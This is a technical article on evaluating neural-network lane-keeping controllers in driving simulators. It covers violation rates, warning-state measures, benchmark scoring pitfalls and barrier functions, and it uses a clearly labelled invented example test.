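# Testing learned lane-keeping controllers for safety in simulation: violation rates, disturbance sweeps and small test suites

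## What a learned lane-keeping controller is and how a simulated test of it runs

Lane keeping means steering a car so that it stays inside its lane. A human driver or another program chooses the route and usually the speed, and the lane-keeping controller sets only the angle of the front wheels, many times a second. Production cars have long used hand-written formulas to do this. A learned lane-keeping controller instead uses a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets their values.

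A trained network contains no readable rule that an engineer could check against the lane edges, so much of the evidence about its safety comes from letting it drive. Because testing on real roads is slow and dangerous, testers start with a simulator, a program that computes how the car moves and what its sensors would register. In the usual test, the network drives the same simulated road repeatedly under increasing disturbance, such as sensor noise or side wind, while the simulator records how often the car leaves the lane and how close it comes to leaving. Each drive, called an episode, runs from a starting state to a fixed end time or an early stop, such as a crash.

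### Inputs and output

Many controllers steer from a camera image. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) tested networks that turn a single colour frame into a steering angle and a throttle setting. The part of the network that steers can be very small. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) used 19 control neurons, which received 32 features of the image.

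Other controllers receive the car's measured state. *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (Tatari, 2026) gives the network four numbers at each step: the lateral error (the sideways distance from the lane centre to the centre of the car), the heading error (the angle between the car's direction and the lane's), the sideways speed and the rate of turn. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) notes that a neural network can estimate lateral offset and heading from a front camera. A second controller can then steer using these estimates, which combines the two designs.

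The output is usually a steering angle, which Tatari limits to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) either way. Some networks produce a planned path instead. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted one such network from a commercial driver-assistance model. It gives eight positions over the next four seconds, and separate software turns them into steering. The test then covers the network and the software together.

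### Three kinds of controller

Imitation learning trains a network to copy recorded driving. The recording pairs each camera image with the driver's steering, and training adjusts the network until the average squared difference between its steering and the driver's is small. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) used 80 hours of data from an automated expert driving in a simulator. In a tenth of the data, they pushed the expert's steering off course so that the recording would include recoveries as well as smooth driving. Gao and colleagues go further and collect training data in the states their own network reaches, with a map-based teacher supplying the correct path back.

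Reinforcement learning needs no driver to copy. The network steers a simulated car, receives a score at each step, and changes so as to raise the total. Tatari's score at step k is

r(k) = −2e(k)² − ψ(k)² − 0.05δ(k)² − 0.1(δ(k) − δ(k−1))²

where e is the lateral error in metres, ψ the heading error and δ the steering angle, both in radians. Each training episode starts within 0.4 m of the lane centre, lasts at most 20 seconds and stops early if the car gets more than 2 m away. The whole training takes 150,000 steps, or about two hours of simulated driving. The penalty grows smoothly with distance from the centre and has no term for the lane edge, so a network can earn a good average score without any special treatment of the last few centimetres.

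A safety layer addresses that gap. It takes the steering that either sort of network proposes and changes it as little as possible to meet a condition that keeps the car within a limit. *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) writes the condition with barrier functions, which are zero or more inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. The layer solves a small optimisation problem at every step. Its guarantee depends on accurate information about the car's surroundings. In the paper's obstacle-avoidance tests, the crash rate was 0.53 without the layer and 0.28 with it, and it fell to 0.03 when the layer received the true obstacle positions instead of camera estimates.

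Some designs look like safety layers but enforce much less. Tatari averages the network's steering with that of a conventional controller, giving the network a weight of about 92%. The average stays within the limit on steering angle, but it does not guarantee that the car stays in the lane, and Tatari states that it cannot prevent every divergence. Anyone judging a test needs to know which of these designs the test used.

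### The car as a bicycle

The simplest simulated car is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and it assumes that the tyres never slip sideways. *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers* (2026) gives the standard equations for the car's position on a map. Measured from the lane centre instead, they become

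e(k+1) = e(k) + Δt · v · sin ψ(k)

ψ(k+1) = ψ(k) + Δt · [ (v/L) · tan δ(k) − κ · v · cos ψ(k) / (1 − κ · e(k)) ]

v is the speed, L the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), Δt the length of a time step and κ the curvature of the road, which is zero on a straight road. Left is positive throughout. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the straight-road form of these equations in its lane-keeping example.

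Suppose a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase is travelling at 20 m/s on a straight road, simulated in steps of 0.1 seconds. It is 0.30 m left of centre and pointing 0.01 radians to the left, and the controller steers 0.005 radians to the right. After one step the lateral error is 0.30 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.32 m, and the heading error has fallen from 0.0100 to 0.0064 radians. The car has moved further from the centre despite the correction because steering changes the heading first, and the new heading affects the position only from the next step. The same delay appears in Tatari's results, where three controllers, all starting 0.2 m off centre, reached an identical peak error of 0.2375 m because none of them could affect the car's position in the first step.

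The model has two limits that matter for a lane test. Its equations follow the rear axle, but lateral error refers to the centre of the car. If the centre is 1.4 m ahead of the axle, a heading error of 0.01 radians makes their lateral positions differ by 1.4 cm. The model also leaves out tyre forces, which matter more in hard cornering or on slippery roads. Tatari's model includes them but requires the car's mass and tyre stiffness.

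### One time step of a closed-loop test

In a closed-loop test the controller's own steering determines its next input. Each time step runs as follows.

1. The simulator turns the car's current state into an observation, by drawing a camera image or by passing on the measured numbers. Sensor noise enters here.
2. The network computes a steering angle from the observation. If there is a safety layer, it corrects the angle.
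3. The simulated steering system applies the angle. An offset, a delay or a random error can make the applied angle differ from the command.
4. The motion equations give the new state. Side wind enters here as an extra push, and so does any mismatch between the simulated car and the one used in training.
5. The simulator records the new state, checks whether the episode should stop, and returns to the first step.

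A disturbance at one step affects later steps. Suppose sensor noise makes the car in the example above appear nearer to the centre than it is, so the network steers 0.003 radians to the right instead of 0.005. Two steps later the car is 3 mm further out than it would have been. This difference is trivial by itself, but the next observation comes from the shifted position, and the next steering angle depends on that observation. Over the following seconds, a good controller shrinks the difference and a poor one lets it grow, which only a closed-loop test can show.

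### Why low prediction error is not enough

Playing recorded images to a network and comparing its steering with the driver's takes much less work than a closed-loop test, but the network's steering can't change the recording. If the network steers wrongly, the next image still shows the road from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the same error moves the car, perhaps to a place that the training data never covered.

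The average error also doesn't show how errors add up over time. In the bicycle model above, if nothing corrects the car, a constant steering error of 0.001 radians moves it 0.9 m sideways in 3.6 seconds. Random errors with the same mean square, independent at each step, would typically move it about 0.17 m. A network with the constant error and one with the random errors would get the same score on recorded data.

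Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to drive in a simulated town and compared each network's squared steering error on recorded data with the share of trips it completed. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39. It rose to 0.77 when the error was measured on images from three cameras, two of them facing 30 degrees to the side. Each success rate came from 25 trips, and that noise must weaken the correlation somewhat, but it cannot be the main cause of the lower figure because both correlations used the same success rates. Error on recorded data is far more informative about driving success when the data include views away from the driver's own line. In one pair of networks with similar prediction error, one completed most trips and the other crashed on every one. Choosing the network with the lowest squared error would have picked the best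 driver in 6 of 12 comparisons.

*VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained only to imitate recorded human driving with networks also trained in a simulator to recover from off-centre positions. Across 18 combinations of sensor and driving condition, the imitation-only networks had the lower prediction error in 17 but the higher crash rate in all 18. For camera networks on urban roads, their squared error was about a twentieth of the other group's, yet their crash rate was 0.146 against 0.004. The comparison favours the second group because it was tested in the simulator it had trained in, although camera and lidar networks ranked in the same order on a real car.

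Other studies found similar results. In Lechner and colleagues' experiments, the network that did best on recorded data failed to drive properly under disturbance. Gao and colleagues report that a variant trained longer on human recordings predicted paths best in its family but added the most at-fault failures, though many of their side experiments used a single training run.

Better error measures on recorded data help to some extent, but none has yet replaced testing the controller by letting it drive. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) reports that errors correlate more closely with driving success when a motion model first converts the predicted controls into a path. Codevilla and colleagues had tried a cruder version, adding up speed-weighted steering errors over several steps, and saw no improvement.

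### Three simulators

Testing a controller in simulation takes little more than the two equations above if the controller works from measured state, but a camera-based controller needs a simulator that can produce images.

VISTA builds its images from real recordings. At each step it updates the car's position with a kinematic model, finds the recorded frame nearest to that position, reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and redraws it from the car's new viewpoint. The images look real, but VISTA can produce them only near the path of the original drive. Xiao and colleagues used it for a lane-keeping test of 1,000 episodes, each of up to 200 steps, and counted the car as crashed if it was more than 2 m off the lane.

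CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving, built on a video-game engine, with adjustable sensors and weather (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017, *CARLA*). A server computes the images and the physics, and the tester's Python program controls the car (*CARJAN*, 2025). Release 0.10.0 moved to Unreal Engine 5.5 (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*), while the later release 0.9.16 still runs on Unreal Engine 4.26 (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*). The same road can look different in the two, which matters for camera-based controllers, so a test report should name the release.

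MetaDrive is a driving simulator designed for reinforcement learning. It assembles new driving scenarios by rule and can also replay real traffic, so a network can train on some roads and be tested on others. *MetaDrive* (2021) includes tasks for safe exploration, in which the network learns by trial and error while limiting dangerous behaviour.

### An invented example

The following test and its numbers are invented. The lane is 3.6 m wide and the car 1.8 m, which leaves 0.9 m on each side when the car is centred. A violation occurs when the car crosses a lane edge, which here means a lateral error above 0.9 m to either side. A lateral error from 0.6 to 0.9 m is a warning state. These limits assume the car is parallel to the lane. Li and colleagues, who use a 3.5 m lane and a 2 m car, require both the front and the rear of the car to stay inside the lane, which is stricter when the car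 is at an angle.

The car drives at 20 m/s. The controller drives ten episodes at each of five disturbance levels. Every episode lasts the full 60 seconds, even after a violation, and the simulator records the state ten times a second.

| Disturbance level | Episodes | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |

One episode covers 1.2 km and yields 600 recorded states. The whole test consists of 50 episodes, which cover 60 km and yield 30,000 recorded states. Five episodes include a violation.

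## Counting lane violations and time in warning states

At disturbance level 2 of the invented test, four of the ten episodes include a violation. To report a violation rate, the tester has to decide which part of the car must cross which line, how long it must stay across, and what to divide by. Each choice can change the rate severalfold, even if the driving is the same.

### What counts as a crossing

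The loosest definition follows the centre of the car. In the invented test's 3.6 m lane, the centre reaches the edge at a lateral error of 1.8 m, when half the car is already in the next lane. The side of the car reaches it at 0.9 m. A car at an angle gets there sooner, because its corners swing outward. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, derive limits that allow for this. For a car of length l and width b in a lane of width w, their clearance to the nearer edge is

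c = w/2 − |e| − ½ · (l · |sin ψ| + b · |cos ψ|)

where e is the lateral error and ψ the heading error. For a 4.5 m car, a heading error of 0.02 radians costs about 4.5 cm of clearance, and a slide at 0.1 radians costs about 22 cm. Yang and colleagues build this formula into their controller, but they report their results with the simpler c = (w − b)/2 − |e|, which overstates the clearance of a sliding car.

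The lane boundary also needs a definition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2017), standard 17361 on lane departure warnings, places it at the centre of the painted marking and counts a departure when the outside of a front wheel crosses it. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026), the European car-safety programme's procedure for testing lane support, measures from the outermost edge of the tyre to the inner side of the marking. Its markings are 10 to 25 cm wide, so the two boundaries lie 5 to 12.5 cm apart, and a shallow crossing can count as a violation under the Euro NCAP definition but not under the ISO one.

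Some tests count only crossings that last a minimum time. Suppose the four excursions at level 2 last 6, 9, 14 and 25 time steps of 0.1 seconds each. Counting every crossing gives four episodes out of ten with a violation, while a one-second minimum gives two and a two-second minimum gives one. On a real road, a minimum duration can screen out measurement noise, but in simulation the car's exact position is known, so this reason mostly doesn't apply. A one-second excursion into oncoming traffic is also long enough for a collision. Counting every crossing and listing its duration is safer.

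The definition of a violation should also state how far apart two crossings must be to count separately, since a car weaving along the edge may cross it three times in a second. It should set a recording frequency too, because a shallow crossing can be missed between records. At ten records per second, a car drifting sideways at 0.7 m/s moves 7 cm from one record to the next. Euro NCAP requires at least 100 records per second on the test track, and a simulator can easily match that.

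### What to divide by

With one excursion in each of the four violating episodes, level 2 gives three quite different rates.

| Unit | Calculation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Time steps | 54 of 6,000 | 0.9% |
| Kilometres | 4 in 12 km | 0.33 per km |

All three figures are correct, and they come from the same drives. A reader who sees only "0.9%" will probably imagine a much better controller than a reader who sees only "40%".

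The rate per episode depends on episode length. If excursions happened at random at 0.33 per kilometre, about 33% of 1.2 km episodes and about 86% of 6 km episodes would include at least one. This rate therefore can't be used to compare tests with different episode lengths. The share of time combines how often the car leaves the lane with how long it stays out, so four brief excursions and one of 5.4 seconds both give 0.9%. Dividing the number of excursions by the number of steps is worse, since recording twice as often would halve the result. The rate per kilometre avoids these problems but depends on speed, and a stationary car adds nothing to the distance.

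When episodes differ in length, the violation rate also depends on how they are combined. *TransFuser* (2022), which introduced a driving network tested in CARLA, divides total infractions by total kilometres driven. Averaging the episodes' separate rates can give a very different result. If one episode ends with a violation after 0.2 km and another runs for 1.2 km without one, the rate from the totals is 0.71 violations per kilometre, while the average of the two rates is 2.5. *TransFuser* reports off-road driving as a percentage of kilometres driven, which can't be added to a count of events.

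For a lane-keeping test with fixed-length episodes, the share of episodes with a violation is a good headline figure if the episode length is reported with it. Also reporting the number and duration of excursions lets readers calculate the other rates.

### Episodes that end early

Every episode in the invented test runs for its full 60 seconds, but many simulators stop an episode once the car leaves the lane. If the four violating episodes had stopped at their first violating step, halfway through on average, the record would contain 4 violating steps among 4,800, and the share of time in violation would fall from 0.9% to 0.08%. The distance would shrink to 9.6 km, so the rate per kilometre would rise to 0.42. Only the share of violating episodes would stay the same, at 40%. The record would also omit any later violations in those episodes, and it would not show whether a car was about to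 return to its lane or run off the road.

An episode can also end early without a violation because the car brakes to a stop, a safety layer finds no permissible steering angle, or the program crashes. If two of the six clean episodes at level 2 had ended this way, counting them as clean would give 4 violations in 10 episodes, and dropping them would give 4 in 8. A reader couldn't tell from either figure that only four episodes finished without a violation.

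Stopping before the end of the route could raise a car's score on CARLA's public leaderboard. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed times a penalty factor. In version 2.0, each infraction multiplied that factor by a weight below one. With a weight of 0.6, a car that commits four evenly spaced infractions over the whole route scores 100 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 13. If it stops halfway, after two infractions, it scores 50 × 0.6² = 18. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the effect is strongest on long routes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) worked out when the score peaks before the end of the route, and tried a revised calculation under which models that stopped after one kilometre scored much lower.

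Version 2.1 uses a penalty factor of 1/(1 + Σ c·n), where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is its weight, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). If infractions occur at a steady rate, the score after a fraction x of the route is proportional to x/(1 + kx), where k is the weighted total of infractions over a full route. This expression increases until the end of the route, so stopping early no longer raises the score. A single score still mixes different failures. In version 2.0, as *SimLingo* (2025) describes it, driving off the road lowers the route completion but not the penalty factor, so readers cannot tell from the final score whether a car stopped short or left the road.

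A joint failure rule handles early endings more simply by counting an episode as a failure if the car misses its goal or breaks the safety limit. The tester sets the goal in advance, for example covering at least 1.1 of the 1.2 km within 60 seconds. Counting the two stopped cars, level 2 then has 6 failures in 10 episodes. Listing the causes separately helps because a car that stops in its lane and a car that leaves it need different fixes.

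*Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (Liao and Yang, 2026) shows why the rule has to include the goal. In its experiment, a simulated heavy vehicle had to follow a winding path on a slippery surface, with safety limits on sideslip, rate of turn, sideways acceleration and roll. Switching off the part of the controller that learns the noise level raised the average safety margin from 62% to 86%, the highest of the four variants, but only because the vehicle stopped following the path and drove off in a straight line. Its typical lateral error reached 86.8 m, compared with 1.2 m for the full controller.

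### Four measures on the same drives

Yang and colleagues report several measures for every controller in *VLM-CASE*, so the measures can be compared directly. In their system, a vision-language model, a network that can describe images in words, estimates the road surface and visibility from camera images. A conventional optimising controller then steers within limits that depend on those estimates. The steering is therefore not learned, but this does not affect how the measures behave. A run succeeds if the car completes its route within the lane, which is a joint rule of the kind described above.

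The tests without other traffic used two routes in CARLA, a 350 m urban route and a 1,000 m route with highway sections. Each controller drove each route at three speeds, three times per speed, for a total of 18 runs on each surface. The results on snow were as follows.

| Controller | Successful runs | Failures per km | Smallest clearance, averaged over runs | Mean lateral error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
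| No safety limits | 6 of 18 | 1.67 | −0.07 m | 0.06 m |
| Limits fixed for a dry road | 6 of 18 | 1.68 | −0.14 m | 0.05 m |
| Limits adapted to the surface | 18 of 18 | 0 | 0.18 m | 0.20 m |

The controllers that left the lane in two thirds of their runs look three to four times better on mean lateral error than the adaptive controller, which never left it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to early termination. A failed run stops at the lane edge, so its average covers mostly the easy driving before the bend, while the adaptive controller's average covers every bend at every speed.

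Early termination also affects failures per kilometre. Twelve failures at 1.67 per kilometre imply about 7.2 km of driving, whereas 18 complete runs would have covered 12.15 km and given a rate of 0.99 for the same number of failures. In a second experiment on snow, in which a car ahead braked to a stop, two controllers each failed 9 of 18 runs, but the first had 2.09 failures per kilometre and the second 1.62, only because the second drove farther in total.

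The smallest clearance in each run is the most informative continuous measure, but averaging it over runs can hide lane departures. In the braking experiment on snow, half the runs with the fixed-limit controller failed, mostly because the car left the lane. The average smallest clearance was still 0.08 m, which suggests that the car just stayed inside. The large standard deviation, 0.68 m, is a sign that some clearances were negative. Listing the smallest clearances, or counting the negative ones, would show the departures directly.

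### When the measure becomes the training target

A measure that works well for comparing existing controllers can stop working once developers train controllers to score well on it. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined this with NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second driving plans in recorded traffic scenes. NAVSIM's original score multiplies two pass marks, one for avoiding at-fault collisions and one for staying on the drivable area, by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, and it does not include lane keeping.

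An extended version of the score adds a lane-keeping rule. A counter goes up by one at every time step the car is more than 0.5 m from the centreline, and resets to zero when the car comes back within 0.5 m. The counter holds its value in intersections. The plan fails if the counter reaches two seconds' worth of steps.

In the invented lane, this rule can fail a car that stays inside the lane and pass one that crosses the edge, so it measures sloppy driving more than danger. A car that holds a steady lateral error of 0.55 m fails after two seconds, although its side is still 0.35 m from the lane edge. A car that drifts out to 0.95 m and straight back at 0.5 m/s spends only 1.8 seconds beyond 0.5 m, so it passes even though its side has crossed the lane edge.

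Zhu and colleagues compared seven planners before and after optimisation. Most of the optimised versions were trained with reinforcement learning. GTRS-Dense learned from the score in another way, and TOAD searched for high-scoring plans while driving.

| Planner | Score before → after | Lane keeping before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 |
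| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.875 → 0.866 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.849 → 0.840 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 |

Lane keeping got worse in six of the seven pairs while the score went up, though TOAD's gain in score is within the noise. The exception, NoRD, improved on both, perhaps because it started from a much lower level. Qwen-Drive's lane keeping also improved slightly on two sets of harder scenes, so the decline is common but doesn't always occur. The extended score includes lane keeping but still rose for both ReCogDrive planners because gains elsewhere outweighed the loss, so adding a neglected quantity to the score doesn't fully protect it.

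A more direct test used 42 pairs of plans that matched in progress, comfort and the other scored properties. One plan in each pair followed its route, and the other was shifted sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 m into oncoming lanes. The shifted cars travelled 8.8 m in the wrong direction on average, but the two groups' mean scores differed by 0.00002.

The count of road departures also depended on the software that turned a plan into motion. In 288 closed-loop scenes, Zhu and colleagues either moved the car exactly along the planned path or had a tracking controller steer a bicycle model to follow it. Optimisation raised Qwen-Drive's road departures from 26 to 111 with exact playback but cut them from 66 to 27 with the tracking controller. Similarly, it worsened the overall scores of both ReCogDrive planners with exact playback and improved them with the controller, while NoRD and TOAD improved under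 both methods. A violation rate therefore measures the combined behaviour of the network and the simulated steering that carries out its commands.

A lane-keeping test is more informative when it uses a measure that played no part in training or choosing the network. Tatari's training score has no term for the lane edge, so counting violations checks something that the training did not directly optimise. If a developer tries twenty networks and keeps the one with the fewest violations, the count loses this advantage, and the chosen network needs to be tested on new episodes.

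### Two ways to define a warning state

Violations are rare in a good controller, so testers also count how often the car comes close. The simplest warning state uses clearance: the car is in it when

0 ≤ c < c_w

for a chosen threshold c_w. In the invented test c_w is 0.3 m. (A threshold on a barrier value works in a similar way.)

Clearance takes no account of where the car is heading. The time to line crossing does. ISO gives its simplest form as

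T = D / V

where D is the sideways distance from the car to the line and V the speed at which the car approaches it. For a car on a straight road V is v · sin ψ, with v the forward speed and ψ the heading error towards the line. If the car runs parallel to the line or away from it, T is infinite.

A car travelling at 20 m/s with a heading error of 0.02 radians approaches the lane edge at 0.4 m/s, so with 0.5 m of clearance it would cross the edge in 1.25 seconds. A second car, 0.2 m from the edge but parallel to it, would never cross if it held its heading. A clearance threshold of 0.3 m flags only the second car, and a time threshold of 1.5 seconds flags only the first, so a test should record both clearance and time to crossing.

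The formula assumes that the car keeps its present heading, so it raises alarms about cars that are already turning back. Yang and colleagues use a stricter calculation in their safety limits. They ask how far the car could still drift if its sideways speed lasted for a response time ρ and the tyres then stopped the movement at the available sideways deceleration a:

d = V · ρ + V² / (2a)

With V at 0.4 m/s and a response time of half a second, d is 0.21 m on a dry road and 0.24 m on snow. At 1 m/s, these distances rise to 0.56 m and 0.76 m. A tester could call any state with less clearance than d a warning state. The threshold would then be larger at higher speeds and on slippery roads, but the tester would have to know the friction.

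### Total time, entries and longest stay

The most common measure of warning states in an episode is the total time spent in them. The number of entries and the longest single stay describe how that time is divided. The following two invented episodes each contain six seconds in the warning state.

| | Slow drift | Sharp swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Total time in warning state | 6 s | 6 s |
| Entries | 1 | 6 |
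| Longest stay | 6 s | 1 s |
| Smallest clearance | 0.25 m | 0.05 m |
| Shortest time to line crossing | 9 s | 0.2 s |

In the slow drift, the car's lateral error rises from 0.60 m to 0.65 m and then returns. In the other episode, the car enters the warning state six times at a sideways speed of 1 m/s, turning back each time 5 cm before the edge. A gust that pushed both cars another 10 cm outward would put only the swerving car over the line. Total warning time doesn't distinguish the two episodes, and the longest stay makes the slow drift look more dangerous. The number of entries ranks them correctly here but would overstate the danger for a car that moves harmlessly back and forth across the threshold. The smallest clearance and the shortest time to line crossing identify the dangerous episode directly, which is a good reason to report them next to any warning time.

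Total time can also mislead because a car leaves the warning state when it crosses the lane edge. A controller that quickly drives out of the lane therefore builds up very little warning time, and as disturbance grows, warning time can fall while violations rise. Counting all time below the clearance threshold, including time outside the lane, removes this effect.

### Thresholds in standards

The choice of 0.3 m and 1.5 seconds need not be arbitrary, because standards for lane departure warnings in production cars contain comparable figures. ISO allows a warning to begin anywhere between an earliest and a latest line. For passenger cars the latest line lies 0.3 m outside the lane boundary, and for trucks and buses 1 m outside. A system can therefore meet the standard and still warn only after the car has crossed the edge. The earliest line lies inside the lane, and its distance from the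 boundary depends on the sideways speed V:

| Sideways speed | Earliest warning, distance inside the boundary |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 m/s | 0.75 m |
| 0.5 to 1.0 m/s | V × 1.5 s |
| Above 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m |

In the middle range, this is a time to line crossing of 1.5 seconds. The limits exist to spare drivers needless alarms, so they don't mark where danger starts. In the hypothetical lane, a threshold of 0.75 m would put the car in a warning state whenever it was more than 0.15 m off centre. The 0.3 m threshold falls well inside the permitted zone.

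In Euro NCAP's road-edge tests, a car travelling at 50 to 100 km/h drifts towards the edge at a controlled 0.2 to 0.7 m/s, and the system under test must keep the tyre within a required distance of the edge. A test ends two seconds after the car has turned back or has failed to stay within that distance, so the record includes what happened next. Testers switch lane centring off, so the results apply to systems that intervene at the last moment, not to those that steer continuously. The drift speeds are still useful for setting thresholds in simulation. At those speeds, a car 0.3 m from the edge would reach it in 0.4 to 1.5 seconds.

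### A limit on bad steps in a sliding window

Instead of adding up warning time over a whole episode, a tester can limit how much of it may fall within any short period. Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, use such a limit inside a controller and prove a guarantee for it. Their method starts from a barrier function h. At each step they compute

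r = dh/dt + κ · h

where κ is a positive constant. The value r is low when the car is near the limit, when it is approaching the limit fast, or both. A step is bad if r falls below a chosen margin δ. The controller counts the bad steps among the last W, and once the count reaches M it switches from a permissive safety layer to a more cautious one.

The guarantee rests on bookkeeping. Every good step adds at least a certain amount to h, in proportion to δ. Every bad step subtracts at most an amount in proportion to ν, the worst shortfall that the safety layer permits. Old contributions fade by a factor μ = exp(−κ · Δt) per step, with Δt the length of a step, so the worst order has all the bad steps at the end. If a window starts in a safe state and contains at most M bad steps, it also ends in a safe state whenever

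μ^M · (1 − μ^(W−M)) · δ ≥ (1 − μ^M) · ν

Chang and colleagues allow one bad step in five, with δ = 1 and κ = 1, and obtain a largest permissible ν of 3.8. Four good steps can thus offset one bad step nearly four times as large. From these values, the time step works out to about 0.02 seconds, so the five-step window covers only a tenth of a second. The proof applies to the end of the window, not to every moment within it.

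The idea applies to lane tests only if the tester also keeps its definition of a bad step. Suppose a tester instead defines warning states by clearance and allows at most 20 warning steps in any five seconds. The slow drift breaks this limit with 50 warning steps, but the sharp swerves stay within it if they come ten seconds apart, since each has only 10. With r as the criterion, the clearance as h, κ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the slow drift has no bad steps, while the first six of the ten warning steps in each swerve are bad.

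Chang and colleagues tested the controller on avoiding pedestrians, not on lane keeping. In 300 runs with three pedestrians and large errors in their measured positions, the permissive layer alone kept its distance in 67% of runs, the cautious layer alone in 98%, and the version that switches between them based on the count of bad steps in 96%. Across 300 runs covering all their scenarios, the switching version used the cautious layer in under 3% of time steps. This suggests the count triggered the cautious layer when it mattered, although that layer also handles measurement noise better, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. All their other measures cover only successful runs, so the permissive layer's average closest distance of 6.3 m excludes the third of runs in which it came too close.

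### Whether warning time predicts violations

Traffic researchers call a quantity that stands in for crashes a surrogate safety measure. Time to collision is a familiar example, and warning time is another. Warning time is useful because it can still be measured when violations are too rare to observe. In the invented test, suppose the lateral error at level 2 followed a bell curve around the lane centre, with 0.9% of the time beyond 0.9 m. The car would then spend about 7% of the time in the warning state. With half the spread, 6,000 time steps would contain about three warning steps, but a violation would occur in only about one in six million time steps.

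The calculation works only if the car's lateral position follows the bell curve all the way to the lane edge. A controller with a constant steering offset might hold the car at 0.7 m and never cross the edge. Another might drive perfectly for an hour and then leave the lane at a faded marking, with no time in a warning state until the last second. Neither behaviour is unusual for a neural network.

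Published results are mixed on whether surrogate measures predict failures. In *VLM-CASE*'s braking experiment, all four controllers succeeded in every run on the dry road, but their average minimum times to collision differed. The controller without safety limits had the shortest, at 1.5 seconds, and it failed half its runs on the wet road and 17 of 18 on snow. However, the controller with the longest time on the dry road, 3.5 seconds, failed half its runs on snow by leaving the lane. The other two both averaged 2.7 seconds, but on snow one failed half its runs and the other failed none. Because the measure covers only the car ahead, it helped identify the controller that followed too closely but not the ones that took bends too fast.

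Clearance in one condition was no better a guide to safety in another. In the runs without traffic, the adaptive controller's smallest clearance per run averaged 0.65 m on the wet road, against 0.70 m for the other two. On snow it stayed in the lane in every run, while the other two each failed 12 of 18. Three controllers, two of them nearly identical, are too few to establish a trend, but this counterexample shows that a comfortable distance in mild conditions does not guarantee one in harsh conditions.

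Liao and Yang compute their safety margin from the same quantities as the vehicle's limits, so it is bound to dip when a vehicle breaks those limits and stay high when it doesn't. They present this pattern as evidence that the margin is predictive, but a predictive margin would have to dip before the violation. For the controller without safety constraints, the margin stayed moderate for about nine seconds on the winding path and then collapsed. Their summary figures are even less informative. In another test, the same controller reached a sideslip angle of 64 degrees, against a limit of 8.6, yet its overall margin was +28%, presumably because that figure averages over the whole drive.

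On this evidence, time in warning states can reveal the kind of weakness it measures when the test conditions already bring that weakness out. The evidence doesn't show that a controller with little warning time will rarely leave its lane under stronger or different disturbances.

Testers can check on their own data whether time in the warning state predicts violations. A car has to pass through the warning state on its way out of the lane, so the warning steps of the crossing itself should not count as a prediction. One way to exclude them is to take only the episodes without a violation in the first 30 seconds and test whether warning time in that period predicts violations in the last 30 seconds. The comparison should also stay within one disturbance level, because stronger disturbance increases both warning time and violations and would make them look related even if neither predicted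 the other. The invented test has far too few violating episodes for this check, with four at level 2 and one at level 1.5.

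## What barrier values measure

A barrier function can combine clearance, which describes where the car is, and time to line crossing, which describes where it is heading, into one number called the barrier value. A simulator can log this value at every time step. Its meaning depends on how the designer wrote the function.

### One safe set, two scales

In the invented test, the safe set contains every state with a lateral error of at most 0.9 m. Two barrier functions describe it equally well:

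h₁ = 0.81 − e²

h₂ = 0.9 − |e|

Both h₁ and h₂ are positive inside the lane, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. For a car parallel to the lane, h₂ is the clearance in metres. h₁ is in square metres and has no kink at the lane centre, which makes its rate of change easier to work with.

| Lateral error | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 m | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 m | 0.45 | 0.30 |
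| 0.85 m | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 m | −0.19 | −0.10 |

A minimum barrier value of 0.09 therefore means 5 cm of clearance under h₁ and 9 cm under h₂. Without the formula, readers can interpret only the sign of the value.

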